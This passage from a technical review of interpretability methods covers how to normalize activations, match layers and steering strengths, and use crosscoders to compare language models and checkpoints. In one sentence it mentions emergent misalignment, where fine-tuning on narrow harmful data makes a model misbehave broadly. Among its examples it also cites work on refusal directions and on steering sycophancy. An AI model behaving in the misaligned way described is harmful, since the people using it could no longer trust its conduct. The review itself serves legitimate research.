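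Leaving out the first token is simpler and sometimes sufficient. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7%, so the dominant direction must also be present at other tokens.

Removing dominant coordinates and standardizing can lead to opposite conclusions. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether a refusal direction lay in a subspace of moral concepts. After standardizing, the refusal direction's projection onto the subspace was 0.20, compared with 0.10 for control directions, which suggests an overlap. After removing the dominant coordinates, the refusal direction's projection was almost the same, at 0.21, but the controls' were 0.45 to 0.55. The same disagreement appeared in Llama-3.1-8B. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that such a subspace is too degenerate for either correction to repair, and that the test needs a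 different prompt format or token position.

### Whitening

Whitening rescales activations along their principal components, so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. It doesn't depend on the coordinate system. If v and w are concept directions, their cosine after whitening is

cos_C(v, w) = vᵀC⁻¹w / √(vᵀC⁻¹v · wᵀC⁻¹w)

With the exact covariance matrix, this value stays the same under any invertible linear map of the activations.

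Whitening's disadvantage is that it amplifies noise. It gives every direction equal weight, so it magnifies a direction in which activations vary by 0.01 a thousand times more than one in which they vary by 10. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 study by Saraswatula and Klindt in which whitening improved concept detection from sparse features but made activation reconstruction less accurate.

Small variances are also hard to estimate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in all of 4,096 directions and a researcher estimates it from 10,000 independent samples. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices, the estimated variances will range from about 0.13 to 2.7. Whitening new activations with these estimates would give some directions about 20 times the variance of others, although all were equal before whitening.

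With fewer samples than coordinates, the estimated variance is exactly zero in some directions, and dividing by it is impossible. Three papers handle this differently:

- *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) adds 0.001 to every variance before inverting the matrix. It estimates each layer's covariance from 600 activations, which can vary in at most 599 directions. Every other direction gets a weight of 1/0.001 = 1,000, compared with about 1 for a direction with a variance of 1. The cosine could therefore depend mostly on directions about which the sample contains no information, unless the concept directions come from the same activations.
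- *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) gives unseen directions a weight of zero. The paper reports that this systematically shortens the whitened activation of the correct answer, and corrects it by rescaling that activation in part of the calculation.
- *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) drops directions whose variance is at most 10⁻¹⁰ of the largest. This avoids division by zero but still allows whitening to magnify some directions 100,000 times more than others.

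Adding a fixed constant such as 0.001 also makes the result depend on overall scale again. If all activations double, their variances quadruple and the constant has less effect. Setting the constant to a fixed fraction of the average variance avoids this.

### Using the model's own normalization layer

Applying the model's own normalization layer needs no reference sample, and in a pre-norm model it gives exactly what the next block receives. But the attention and MLP blocks in a layer usually have separate gains, so there are two normalized versions to choose from. Folding the gains into the next weight matrix also changes the normalized activations without changing the model's behavior. Leaving out the gains avoids both problems, but the result is then just the unit-length activation multiplied by √d (after centering, for LayerNorm).

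LayerNorm often makes little difference to fitted probes. Vigneaux and colleagues trained structural probes on GPT-2-base before and after LayerNorm. A structural probe is a linear map trained so that the squared distances between words approximate the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. LayerNorm's shift cancels when the probe subtracts one word's vector from another's. The probe's matrix can absorb the centering and the gain, but not the division by the standard deviation, which differs from token to token.

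The share of grammatical links that the probes recovered was 0.005 lower on average after normalization. The best scores were 0.7755 before and 0.7741 after. The gap exceeded 0.015 only at the deepest points in the model, where norms grow sharply. A fixed concept direction can't adapt to normalization as a probe can, so this result doesn't extend to projections onto a fixed direction.

Ignoring normalization causes a much larger error when the normalization acts on a block's output. Reblitz-Richardson calculated how much each attention head in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct contributes to the residual stream along a refusal direction. The contributions of the heads, MLP blocks and embedding should add up to the total in the stream, but they came to 3.05 times that amount. OLMo 3 normalizes each block's output before adding it to the stream, and the calculation had left this step out.

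The correction is simple because, for a given token, RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number:

g / √(mean(x²) + ε)

Here x is the block's output before normalization, with all its heads combined. Multiplying each head's contribution by these numbers brought the ratio to 0.9999. It also raised the MLP blocks' share from 0.23 to 0.384, so the error had distorted the relative importance of components as well as their size. Llama and Qwen models add block outputs without normalizing them, so the calculation needs no correction there. An uncorrected comparison between families could have made OLMo's components look about three times as influential as they are.

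The original check missed the problem because it only required the ratio to be at least 0.90. Reblitz-Richardson now also requires it to be at most 1.10.

### When normalization changes the sign of a result

*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) shows how much can depend on these choices. Earlier papers had reported that untrained networks match activity in the primary visual cortex at least as well as trained networks do, and this study reexamines one such result, from Leutenegger's own earlier work. The method computes how much the network's responses differ between each pair of images, does the same for the brain's responses, and correlates the two sets of differences.

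The untrained network's correlation was 0.030 higher than the trained network's with raw activations, but 0.011 lower with standardized activations. Leutenegger tried 28 combinations of normalization and distance measure. The untrained network was clearly ahead in 5 and the trained network in 9, while the other 14 were inconclusive.

The untrained network's advantage came largely from the reference sample used to standardize the brain data. Leutenegger had standardized the responses over all of a subject's 9,840 trials, but the 720 images in the analysis came from a single session, so that session's average response pattern remained in the data. Removing it reduced the advantage from 0.030 to 0.005.

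A second dataset supports this explanation. When the brain responses were standardized within each session, none of the 28 analyses favored the untrained network. Leutenegger predicted that the untrained network's advantage would appear if the responses were left raw, and it did, at 0.116 and in all eight subjects. The correlations in the first dataset were small, between 0.008 and 0.053, so they are easier to reverse than strong ones.

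### Choosing the reference sample

The reference sample should resemble the data in format and token position, but shouldn't be so narrow that it contains the effect itself. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) standardizes each coordinate over the tokens of a single response. This is useful for finding changes within a response, but it makes every coordinate, and therefore every projection, average zero over that response. A reply that is flattering throughout and one that is never flattering would both have an average flattery score of zero.

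A change in the reference statistics can also look like a change in the model. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) studies a network that predicts how a simulated environment will change. One of the network's normalization layers uses a stored mean and variance. Recalculating the mean and variance for one checkpoint, without changing any weights, raised the effective dimension of its representations from 16.5 to 67.8.

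When comparing two checkpoints, researchers can fit the normalization separately in each, or once on the base model and apply it to both. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers* fits its whitening separately, while *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment* estimates its covariance from the base model. The invented checkpoints from the beginning show how either choice can go wrong. In A, B and C, the projections of neutral texts had standard deviations of 2, 4 and 2. Suppose training from A could also produce D or E. In D, every text's projection rises by 2. In E, projections along this direction double, but the typical norm stays at 100.

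The table standardizes projections using the neutral texts as the reference sample. Each cell gives the average for trait texts, then for neutral texts.

| Checkpoint | What training did | Raw projection | Fitted separately | Fitted on A | Divided by own norm, then fitted on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (base model) | 6, 4 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B | doubled all activations | 12, 8 | 1, 0 | 4, 2 | 1, 0 |
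| C | raised trait texts only | 8, 4 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| D | raised all texts equally | 8, 6 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| E | doubled this direction only | 12, 8 | 1, 0 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |

Fitting separately makes B, D and E look the same as A. This is right for B, where only the scale changed, but it erases the changes in D and E. For example, if safety training made a model treat every request as more suspicious, subtracting the new average would hide that change. Fitting on A preserves the changes in D and E but makes the doubling in B look like a large increase in the trait.

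For checkpoints of one run, the last column is a good default. It divides each checkpoint's activations by a single number, their typical norm, and uses the base model's mean, standard deviations and any directions to be removed. This assumes that a uniform change of scale is meaningless and that any other change might matter. The typical norm should leave out attention sinks and dominant coordinates, because otherwise growth in one coordinate would make everything else appear to shrink. Even then, you can't tell from the scores whether D's texts carry more of the trait or only have a new offset.

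This default doesn't work between model families, because a mean or covariance computed in one model's coordinates has no meaning in another's. Researchers have to fit the normalization separately for each model and limit their claims to differences within each one, unless they first learn a map between the models or a shared set of features.

*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) uses two controls that would also work for activations. It studies robot-control models that performed worse after fine-tuning, which changed both their weights and their normalization statistics. One control repeats the fine-tuning with the base model's statistics. The other puts the new statistics into the base model without any training, so any change must come from the statistics. When fine-tuning kept the base statistics, success still fell by 47 to 92 percentage points in the three comparisons, so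 the weight updates alone were enough to cause a large loss.

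## How can layers and intervention strengths be matched between models?

Besides recording activations, researchers also change them. Activation steering adds a concept direction to the residual stream while the model is running:

h ← h + α·v

Here v is the concept direction, and the steering coefficient α sets how far the activation moves. Steering can show that a direction affects the model's behavior, which a projection can't. But if the same steering changes one model more than another, the first model may just have been steered at a better layer or with an effectively stronger intervention.

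Layer numbers and coefficients don't carry over from one model to another. Layer 16 is halfway through Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, but 57% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28. Adding a unit vector v with a coefficient of 5 moves an activation of norm 10 by half its length, but an activation of norm 100 by only 5%.

### A trend that disappeared with better measurement

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited steering in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For each concept, such as Paris, they extracted a difference-of-means direction, added it to the model's activations on unrelated prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of words about that concept.

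The first pipeline used the raw direction, a fixed layer, a fixed coefficient and the probability of the first target token. Across five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect grew steadily with size, which made steerability appear to emerge with scale.

The models had not received equal doses, however. The raw direction's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the residual stream's norm, with no clean dependence on model size. An erratic dose can't produce a steady rise by itself, so Wu and colleagues corrected three things:

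- **Strength.** They added c·‖h‖·v/‖v‖, so that c is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the norm.
- **Readout.** They measured the log-probability of target words minus that of control words, such as Paris against Tokyo. A concept passed if its direction raised this difference, the control's direction lowered it and random directions did not raise it.
- **Layer and strength.** They chose both using some of 24 concepts and scored the model on the others. The options were 40%, 60% and 80% of depth, and strengths from 0.25 to 4 times the norm.

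The table compares this with a fixed setting, a strength of 1 at two thirds of the model's depth, which they had tried on an initial set of eight concepts.

| Qwen3 model | Concepts passing, fixed setting | Concepts passing, held-out choice | Average effect, held-out choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
| 4B | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| 8B | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
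| 14B | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

With the held-out choice, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. The largest model is about 4.5 doublings bigger than the smallest, so over the whole range the interval runs from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3. The average effect was about 12, so a rise of 3.3 would matter. Wu and colleagues therefore report no detectable trend, which is a weaker claim than no trend. They estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

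Even this interval is too narrow for a claim about model size in general. It comes from resampling the concepts but not the five models, each of which is a separate training run. An ordinary regression on the five averages in the table gives almost the same slope but a wider interval, about −3.7 to +4.3.

To find out which choice produced the original trend, they tried all four combinations of raw or norm-relative strength with a fixed or held-out setting. None showed a significant trend. Raw strength with a fixed setting gave a slope of +0.22 (−0.02 to +0.62), and norm-relative strength with a held-out setting gave +0.31 (−2.87 to +4.05). They attribute the width of the second interval to using three prompts per concept instead of six, but halving the prompts should make an interval at most about 1.4 times as wide, and this interval is eight times as wide as its counterpart in the main analysis.

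Wu and colleagues conclude that the trend needed all three uncorrected choices, and that correcting any one removes it. The first claim is plausible, since raw strength and a fixed setting were not enough to produce the trend. The second claim goes beyond the experiment, because all four combinations used the new readout. The results show that correcting the readout is enough to remove the trend, but not that correcting only the strength or only the setting would remove it.

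The best-supported result is that steering worked at every size tested. The effect was also clearly positive in all five models with 24 billion parameters or more, ranging from 4.5 in Llama-3.1-70B to 22.9 in Gemma-2-27B.

### Ways to match layers

The simplest method is to compare layers at the same fraction of depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B to every layer of Qwen2.5-14B and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's activations. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers. But the two models share a tokenizer and a training recipe, so this is only weak evidence that relative depth would match layers between model families, such as Llama and Qwen.

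Matching layers by relative depth works less well across model families. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best layers were at 35% to 52% of depth in two Llama models and a Mistral model, but at 63% to 70% in Qwen2.5-7B, so steering all four at half depth would put the Qwen model at a disadvantage. Some of the difference may come from intervention strength, though. Raj chose layers using equal coefficients, and the same coefficient can be a larger fraction of the activation norm in one layer than in another.

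Choosing each model's best layer on held-out data avoids assuming that depths correspond between models. The choice seems reliable, since Raj's interventions had an average effect of 0.125 on the validation data and 0.124 on new test data. But the best layer depends on the task as well as the model. All five of Wu and colleagues' Qwen3 models did best at 80% of depth, the deepest option, so the true optimum may be deeper still. This method suits comparisons of how strongly researchers can steer each model, but it doesn't establish that the chosen layers have the same function.

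A third method pairs the layers with the most similar activations, usually measured by CKA. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) compared a standard model with Engram-27B, which has a built-in lookup memory. Layer 5 of Engram was most similar to about layer 12 of the standard model, a difference that matching by relative depth would miss. But CKA doesn't identify which features two layers share, as *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes, so two layers can match well overall and still differ in how they represent harmfulness. It would also be circular to select the most similar layers and then cite their similarity as evidence that the models work alike.

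### Depth relative to the decision

Researchers can also match layers by whether the model's answer has stopped changing by that layer. They often find where this happens with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and next-token scoring to an intermediate layer and shows which token would score highest there.

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with four options and looked for the layer at which the option the model finally chose rose most sharply in the ranking. This was usually layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (56% of depth) and layer 32 of 40 in Granite-3.3-2B (80%). A researcher who compared the two models at 70% of depth would therefore be reading Llama after this layer and Granite before it.

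The change can be abrupt. On one set of commonsense questions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 26%, about chance, to 87% at layer 25. Llama's rose from 24% to 63% at its decision layer and reached 80% only by the end, so a single layer describes its change less well. The decision layer stayed in place after LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, which makes those checkpoints easier to compare. Heavier training may have more effect. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that reasoning training made a late rise in the answer's probability more pronounced in a 32-billion-parameter model, but the effect was much smaller in a 7-billion-parameter one.

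The logit lens may also place the decision at too late a layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that intermediate activations may not be in the format that the final scoring step expects, so the answer could be settled before the lens can read it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) instead divides each model at the first layer where a probe for correctness beats chance. That layer could be too early, since a probe can find information that the model has not yet used.

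Intervening at several layers gives more direct evidence. Reblitz-Richardson took activations from one version of a request and inserted them into the model's processing of another, to add or remove harmful content. An asymmetry score compared the two effects on refusal and was positive when adding harmful content had the larger effect.

Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B both have 32 layers, so comparing them at layer 16 matches them by both layer number and relative depth. At that layer, the score was +0.82 for Llama and −0.20 for OLMo, a difference of 1.03 when calculated from the unrounded scores (95% interval 0.16 to 1.61). Llama's refusal seemed easy to switch on and hard to switch off.

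Repeating the intervention at other layers suggested a different explanation. In Llama, removing harmful content at layers 8, 12 and 14 reduced refusal, but removing it at layer 16 had almost no effect. In OLMo, removing it at layer 16 still had a large effect. Llama's refusal was apparently determined before layer 16, so the intervention there came too late. At layer 12, before refusal was determined in either model, the scores were −0.28 and −0.54, and the difference shrank to 0.26.

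The latch was therefore probably an artifact, but it's unclear whether a smaller difference remains. Reblitz-Richardson gives no interval for the 0.26, and the measurements at layer 12 are noisy. The effect of removing harm in Llama was −0.11 in one run and −0.57 in another. Layer 12 may also be closer to the decision in Llama than in OLMo.

### Ways to match strength

Raw coefficients can be misleading even within one layer, because concept vectors differ in length. Suppose the activation differences between many pairs of texts all have length L, and the average cosine between these differences is ρ. Their mean has length of about L√ρ, which is 0.8L if ρ is 0.64 but only 0.3L if ρ is 0.09. The same coefficient therefore adds a shorter vector when the differences are less aligned. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that steering is also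 less reliable for such concepts, so comparing concepts at the same raw coefficient would exaggerate the contrast between them.

Most corrections express the intervention strength as a fraction of the activation norm. Raj divides the length of the added vector by the layer's mean norm, while *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) divides it by each token's own norm. For ordinary tokens, the two methods add vectors of nearly the same length, but at an attention sink the second adds an enormous vector because the sink's own norm is so large. Sinks also inflate the layer's mean norm, so the median is safer for the first method.

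In Raj's results, the fraction of the norm is a better guide to general damage than to changes in behavior. Across 56 interventions, it had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the loss of accuracy in predicting ordinary text. In a separate test, Raj steered one behavior and measured the others, always using a vector 0.20 times the norm. The average change was about 0.036 at 42% of depth, but only 0.006 to 0.016 at the six other depths.

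A second option is to match the angle. An additive coefficient changes both the length of an activation and its angle to the concept direction, by amounts that depend on where the activation started. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* chooses a separate coefficient for each token so that all of them reach the same cosine γ. If an activation has norm r and starts at cosine k, the required coefficient on a unit-length direction is

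α = r · (γ·√(1 − k²) / √(1 − γ²) − k)

An activation of norm 100 needs a steering coefficient of 58 to reach a cosine of 0.5 with the steering direction if their cosine starts at 0, but only 25 if it starts at 0.3. Rotating the activation reaches the same angle without changing its length. *Angular Steering* (2025) recommends rotation because norms differ so much between layers and models.

Matching angles may still not match the effective strength of an intervention when one model has a dominant coordinate. In the earlier example, bringing a text with a projection of 3 to a cosine of 0.5 takes a coefficient of about 15 with the shared coordinate of 30, and 2.5 without it. The larger coefficient is right only if the later weights don't already compensate for that coordinate.

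Intervention strength can also be measured relative to how far activations move naturally. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) sets it as a fraction of the typical difference in activations between categories of text in the same model and layer. It also recommends reporting how many outputs changed, so that readers don't mistake the effect of a weak intervention for evidence that the concept has no influence.

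A steering vector only as long as a natural change in activations can be too small to have much effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) measured steering on a scale where 1 is the effect of inserting the target task's activations at all later layers. Full-strength steering scored 0.82 in a Llama model and 0.54 in a Qwen model, but steering at the length of a natural change scored 0.02 and 0.01. At full strength in Qwen, a vector for a different task scored 0.67, slightly higher than the correct vector, and a random direction scored 0.18. Researchers therefore need to compare high-strength steering with controls of the same length before attributing its effect to the concept.

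Researchers can also match the effect on the output. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) uses the largest strength that keeps the change in next-token probabilities below a limit. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) searches for the strength that produces a chosen behavior, such as switching from a safe option to a gamble at a given point. Matching the effect lets researchers compare two models' side effects, or the strength each one needed. It can't show which model is more steerable at a given strength, because the strengths were chosen to produce the same effect in both.

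Testing a single strength is not enough with any of these units, because the effect of steering often rises and then falls as strength increases. Wu and colleagues found this pattern with norm-relative strengths, and the peak came at different strengths in different models. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves for a simplified model that most tokens' probabilities follow such a curve, and reports similar behavior in tests on eleven language models. Tokens unrelated to the concept peak first, so over some range of strengths their probabilities fall while those of related tokens still rise. If the effect peaks at half the norm in one model and at twice the norm in another, a test at exactly the norm is too strong for the first model and too weak for the second. Matching by behavior is also ambiguous, because a strength below the peak and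 one above it can produce the same effect, and at the higher strength the text may already have deteriorated.

### Strength in introspection experiments

Recent experiments on introspection test whether a model can report changes to its own activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 models nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations at every token of one sentence, and asked the models which sentence had been altered. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

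The added vector's length was α times the median norm of the sentence tokens, measured on one unaltered prompt for each checkpoint and layer. At α = 4, adding a vector at right angles to the activation turns the activation by 76°, which leaves little of its original direction.

Even with this correction, accuracy depended strongly on the layer. With the same α, the finished 32-billion-parameter base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time when the vector was injected at layer 0, but only 37.7% of the time at layer 6 of 64.

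With the vector at layer 0, accuracy also rose during training, from chance after 8.4 billion tokens to 89.6% in the finished base model. At the early checkpoint, a linear probe at the answer position could already identify the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, so the intervention was affecting activations there even though the model's accuracy was at chance.

The comparison still favors the finished model because Rubin and colleagues used layer 0 and α = 4, the settings at which that model answered best. They also warn that scaling by the norm doesn't guarantee equal disruption at different checkpoints. Choosing the layer and strength separately for each checkpoint, then scoring each choice on held-out trials, would show how much of the improvement depends on those shared settings.

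## Can a shared set of features put two models on one scale?

A projection can only measure a concept the researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns its own features, so it can reveal changes nobody thought to look for. But autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints learn different dictionaries, and *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) points out that their features therefore can't be compared directly. Researchers can instead apply the base model's dictionary to every checkpoint or train one dictionary on several models at once.

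### Reusing the base model's dictionary

If every checkpoint's activations go through the same autoencoder, each feature has the same weights every time, and a researcher can compare how strongly it activates on the same texts. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Wang and colleagues used this approach to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Wang and colleagues computed how much each feature's activation had changed, then searched the thousand or so that had changed most for the personas responsible.

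Measurements made with the same weights can still be on different scales, because larger activations can switch on extra features, as in the invented checkpoint B. Dividing the activations by their typical norm corrects this, but it can't fix a poor fit like the one Sweeney found when reusing a base model's dictionary on its mathematics version. If training adds something the old dictionary has no feature for, the dictionary either misses it or represents it as small changes in unrelated features. Researchers should therefore report the reconstruction error for each checkpoint.

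Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, start from the base model's dictionary and fine-tune it as well. This should improve the fit, but the meaning of a feature, for example feature 512, can drift during fine-tuning.

### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a dictionary that several layers or models share. For a base model and a chat model made from it, the crosscoder reads both activations of the same token and computes one activation for each feature:

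f = max(0, e_base · h_base + e_chat · h_chat + b)

Here e_base and e_chat are the feature's encoder vectors and b is a constant. Each feature also has a separate decoder vector for each model, d_base and d_chat. The crosscoder rebuilds the two activations by summing over all features:

ĥ_base = Σ f · d_base + c_base

ĥ_chat = Σ f · d_chat + c_chat

Training minimizes the reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty, which keeps most features inactive:

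‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

In the equation s = a + b·θ, the crosscoder's f corresponds to the property θ, the length of the decoder vector to the slope b, and the constant c to the offset a. Because both models share f, the crosscoder puts them on one scale by assuming that they have the same amount of the property on every token. It attributes any difference to the slope, so it would explain the invented checkpoint C by a steeper slope.

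Because the penalty adds the two decoder lengths instead of using their joint length, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²), it encourages features that belong to only one model. If a feature's chat decoder has length 1 and its base decoder has length 0.1, shrinking the base decoder to zero lowers the sum by 0.1 but the joint length by only 0.005.

Researchers then classify each feature by its relative decoder norm:

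Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A score of 0 means the feature is base-only, 0.5 means it is equally strong in both models, and 1 means it is chat-only. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) count features up to 0.1 as base-only, from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and from 0.9 as chat-only. A score of 0.9 means the chat decoder is five times as long as the base decoder. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divide one decoder's length by the sum of both lengths, which would give 0.83 for the same feature, so cut-offs for one formula don't apply to the other.

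### How a difference in scale shifts every score

Suppose the chat model's activations are all k times as large as they would otherwise be, with no other change. Its decoder vectors must then be k times as long, and the scores change as follows:

| Feature | k = 1 | k = 1.25 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the base model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as strong in the base model | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
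| Equally strong in both | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Twice as strong in the chat model | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Only in the chat model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a scale difference of 25%, equally strong features are at the edge of the shared range. At k = 2 they fall outside it, and features that are stronger in the base model fall inside it instead. At k = 5 all equally strong features are classified as chat-only. Reconstruction error also counts k² times as much for the model with larger activations, so training devotes more of the dictionary to that model.

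Lindsey and colleagues avoided this problem in a cross-layer crosscoder by normalizing each layer's activations before training. The same step works for two models. It is especially important when comparing snapshots from pretraining, as *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) does with crosscoders, because activation sizes can change a lot during pretraining.

In Minder and colleagues' comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, larger activations in the chat model shifted the scores to the right. They interpret this as the chat model amplifying representations it shares with the base model. A uniform rescaling that had no effect on behavior would produce the same shift.

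### Features that only look new

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on the middle layer of these two models. With the sparsity penalty above, known as an L1 penalty, 3,176 features were chat-only. These features do not necessarily represent new concepts created by chat training, because the penalty can make a shared concept look chat-only in two ways.

In what is called complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a feature's weaker decoder. If a feature has strength s in a model's activations, the loss is lowest when the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.6, a feature of strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model is reconstructed with strengths 0.7 and 0. Its score is then 1, whereas the true strengths would give 0.85.

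In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with two features, one for each model. Suppose the decoders have length 1 and the concept's activation is 10. One shared feature adds a penalty of λ · 10 · (1 + 1), and two exclusive features add λ · 10 · 1 each, so the total penalty is the same. The researchers found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose decoders had a cosine above 0.9. Some of these pairs may reflect real differences, because in 60% of them the two features activated mainly in different contexts. The two models may represent such a concept in the same way but use it on different texts.

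Their test for both problems is latent scaling ("latent" is another word for feature). It finds the multiple β of a feature's chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations over many tokens x:

β_base = Σ f(x) · (h_base(x) · d_chat) / (‖d_chat‖² · Σ f(x)²)

They compute β_chat the same way from the chat model's activations and take the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. The ratio is near 0 if the base model lacks the feature and near 1 if both models have it equally. To detect shrinkage, they leave the feature out of the crosscoder's reconstruction and fit it to the remaining error. To detect decoupling, they fit it to what the crosscoder reconstructed.

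The ratio also depends on the scale of the activations. If the chat model's activations are five times as large as the other model's, a fully shared feature has a ratio of 0.2 and looks chat-specific. Normalizing the activations first prevents this. Comparing with the ratios of known shared features, as Minder and colleagues did, would reveal the problem.

They then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch, here an average of 100 per token. This rule doesn't penalize decoder length, so it removes the cause of shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because two exclusive features take up two of the available places instead of the one a shared feature would need. The table gives the number of features that appeared exclusive to the fine-tuned model and the percentage of those that were false, meaning latent scaling gave a ratio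 above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Meditron3 (medicine) | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Nemotron (reasoning) | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The 134 features in Gemma do not include everything that chat training added. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest scores, 301 had ratios below 0.2 on both tests, compared with 13 of the L1 features. BatchTopK therefore found more features that were strongly chat-specific, but many of them scored below the 0.9 cut-off.

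An intervention supports this result without relying on latent scaling. Minder and colleagues added sets of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much the predictions still differed from the chat model's. Near the start of the reply, the higher-scoring half of the 3,176 BatchTopK features reduced this difference by 50%, and the lower-scoring half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half. Adding all the features reduced the difference by 78% in both crosscoders. Both crosscoders had therefore captured about the same amount of what separates the models, but the L1 crosscoder's scores poorly predicted which features mattered.

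### Comparing different architectures

A crosscoder can compare models of different widths because each model has its own encoder and decoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken used one to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and another to compare GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

They first had to align the tokens. If one tokenizer keeps "1989" whole and the other splits it into "198" and "9", their algorithm extends the shorter piece until the two texts match, then pairs the activations at the last token of each. It fully aligned more than 99% of 1,000 test texts. They trained each crosscoder on 100 million such pairs from the models' middle layers.

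To match scale, they multiplied each model's activations by a constant that brought the median norm to √((d₁ + d₂)/2), where d₁ and d₂ are the models' widths. For two models of width 4,096, the target is 64. They also left out any activation whose norm was more than twice the batch median, because some of Qwen's activations, especially at the first token, had norms up to ten times the median.

A dominant coordinate can still distort the scores after this correction. In the earlier example with 100 ordinary coordinates and one fixed at 30, the typical norm is about 32 with the fixed coordinate and 10 without it. Scaling both versions to the same median norm makes the ordinary coordinates about 3.2 times as large in the version without the fixed coordinate. A feature that was identical in both before scaling would score 0.16 or 0.84 on Minder and colleagues' scale, depending on which version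 counts as the chat model. Subtracting each model's mean activation before matching the norms would prevent this.

Equal norms also don't guarantee that two models' activations correspond. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) translated activations from one model and inserted them into another. The translated vectors had a norm of about 0.85, compared with 68.70 for the receiving model's own activations. Even after rescaling, the receiving model's accuracy was more than eight percentage points lower than when it was undisturbed.

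Crosscoders tend to favor shared features over features exclusive to one model. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain that a shared feature reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive feature must be active more often to be included in a limited dictionary. In their comparisons, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of the exclusive features responded to unrelated things. To address this, they reserved some features for shared content and penalized those features less.

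Jiralerspong and Bricken instead reserved 5% of their 131,072 features for each model and prevented the other model from using them. Reserved features have a relative decoder norm of 0 or 1 by design, so the score is no longer evidence that the other model lacks the concept. They validated the method in other ways:

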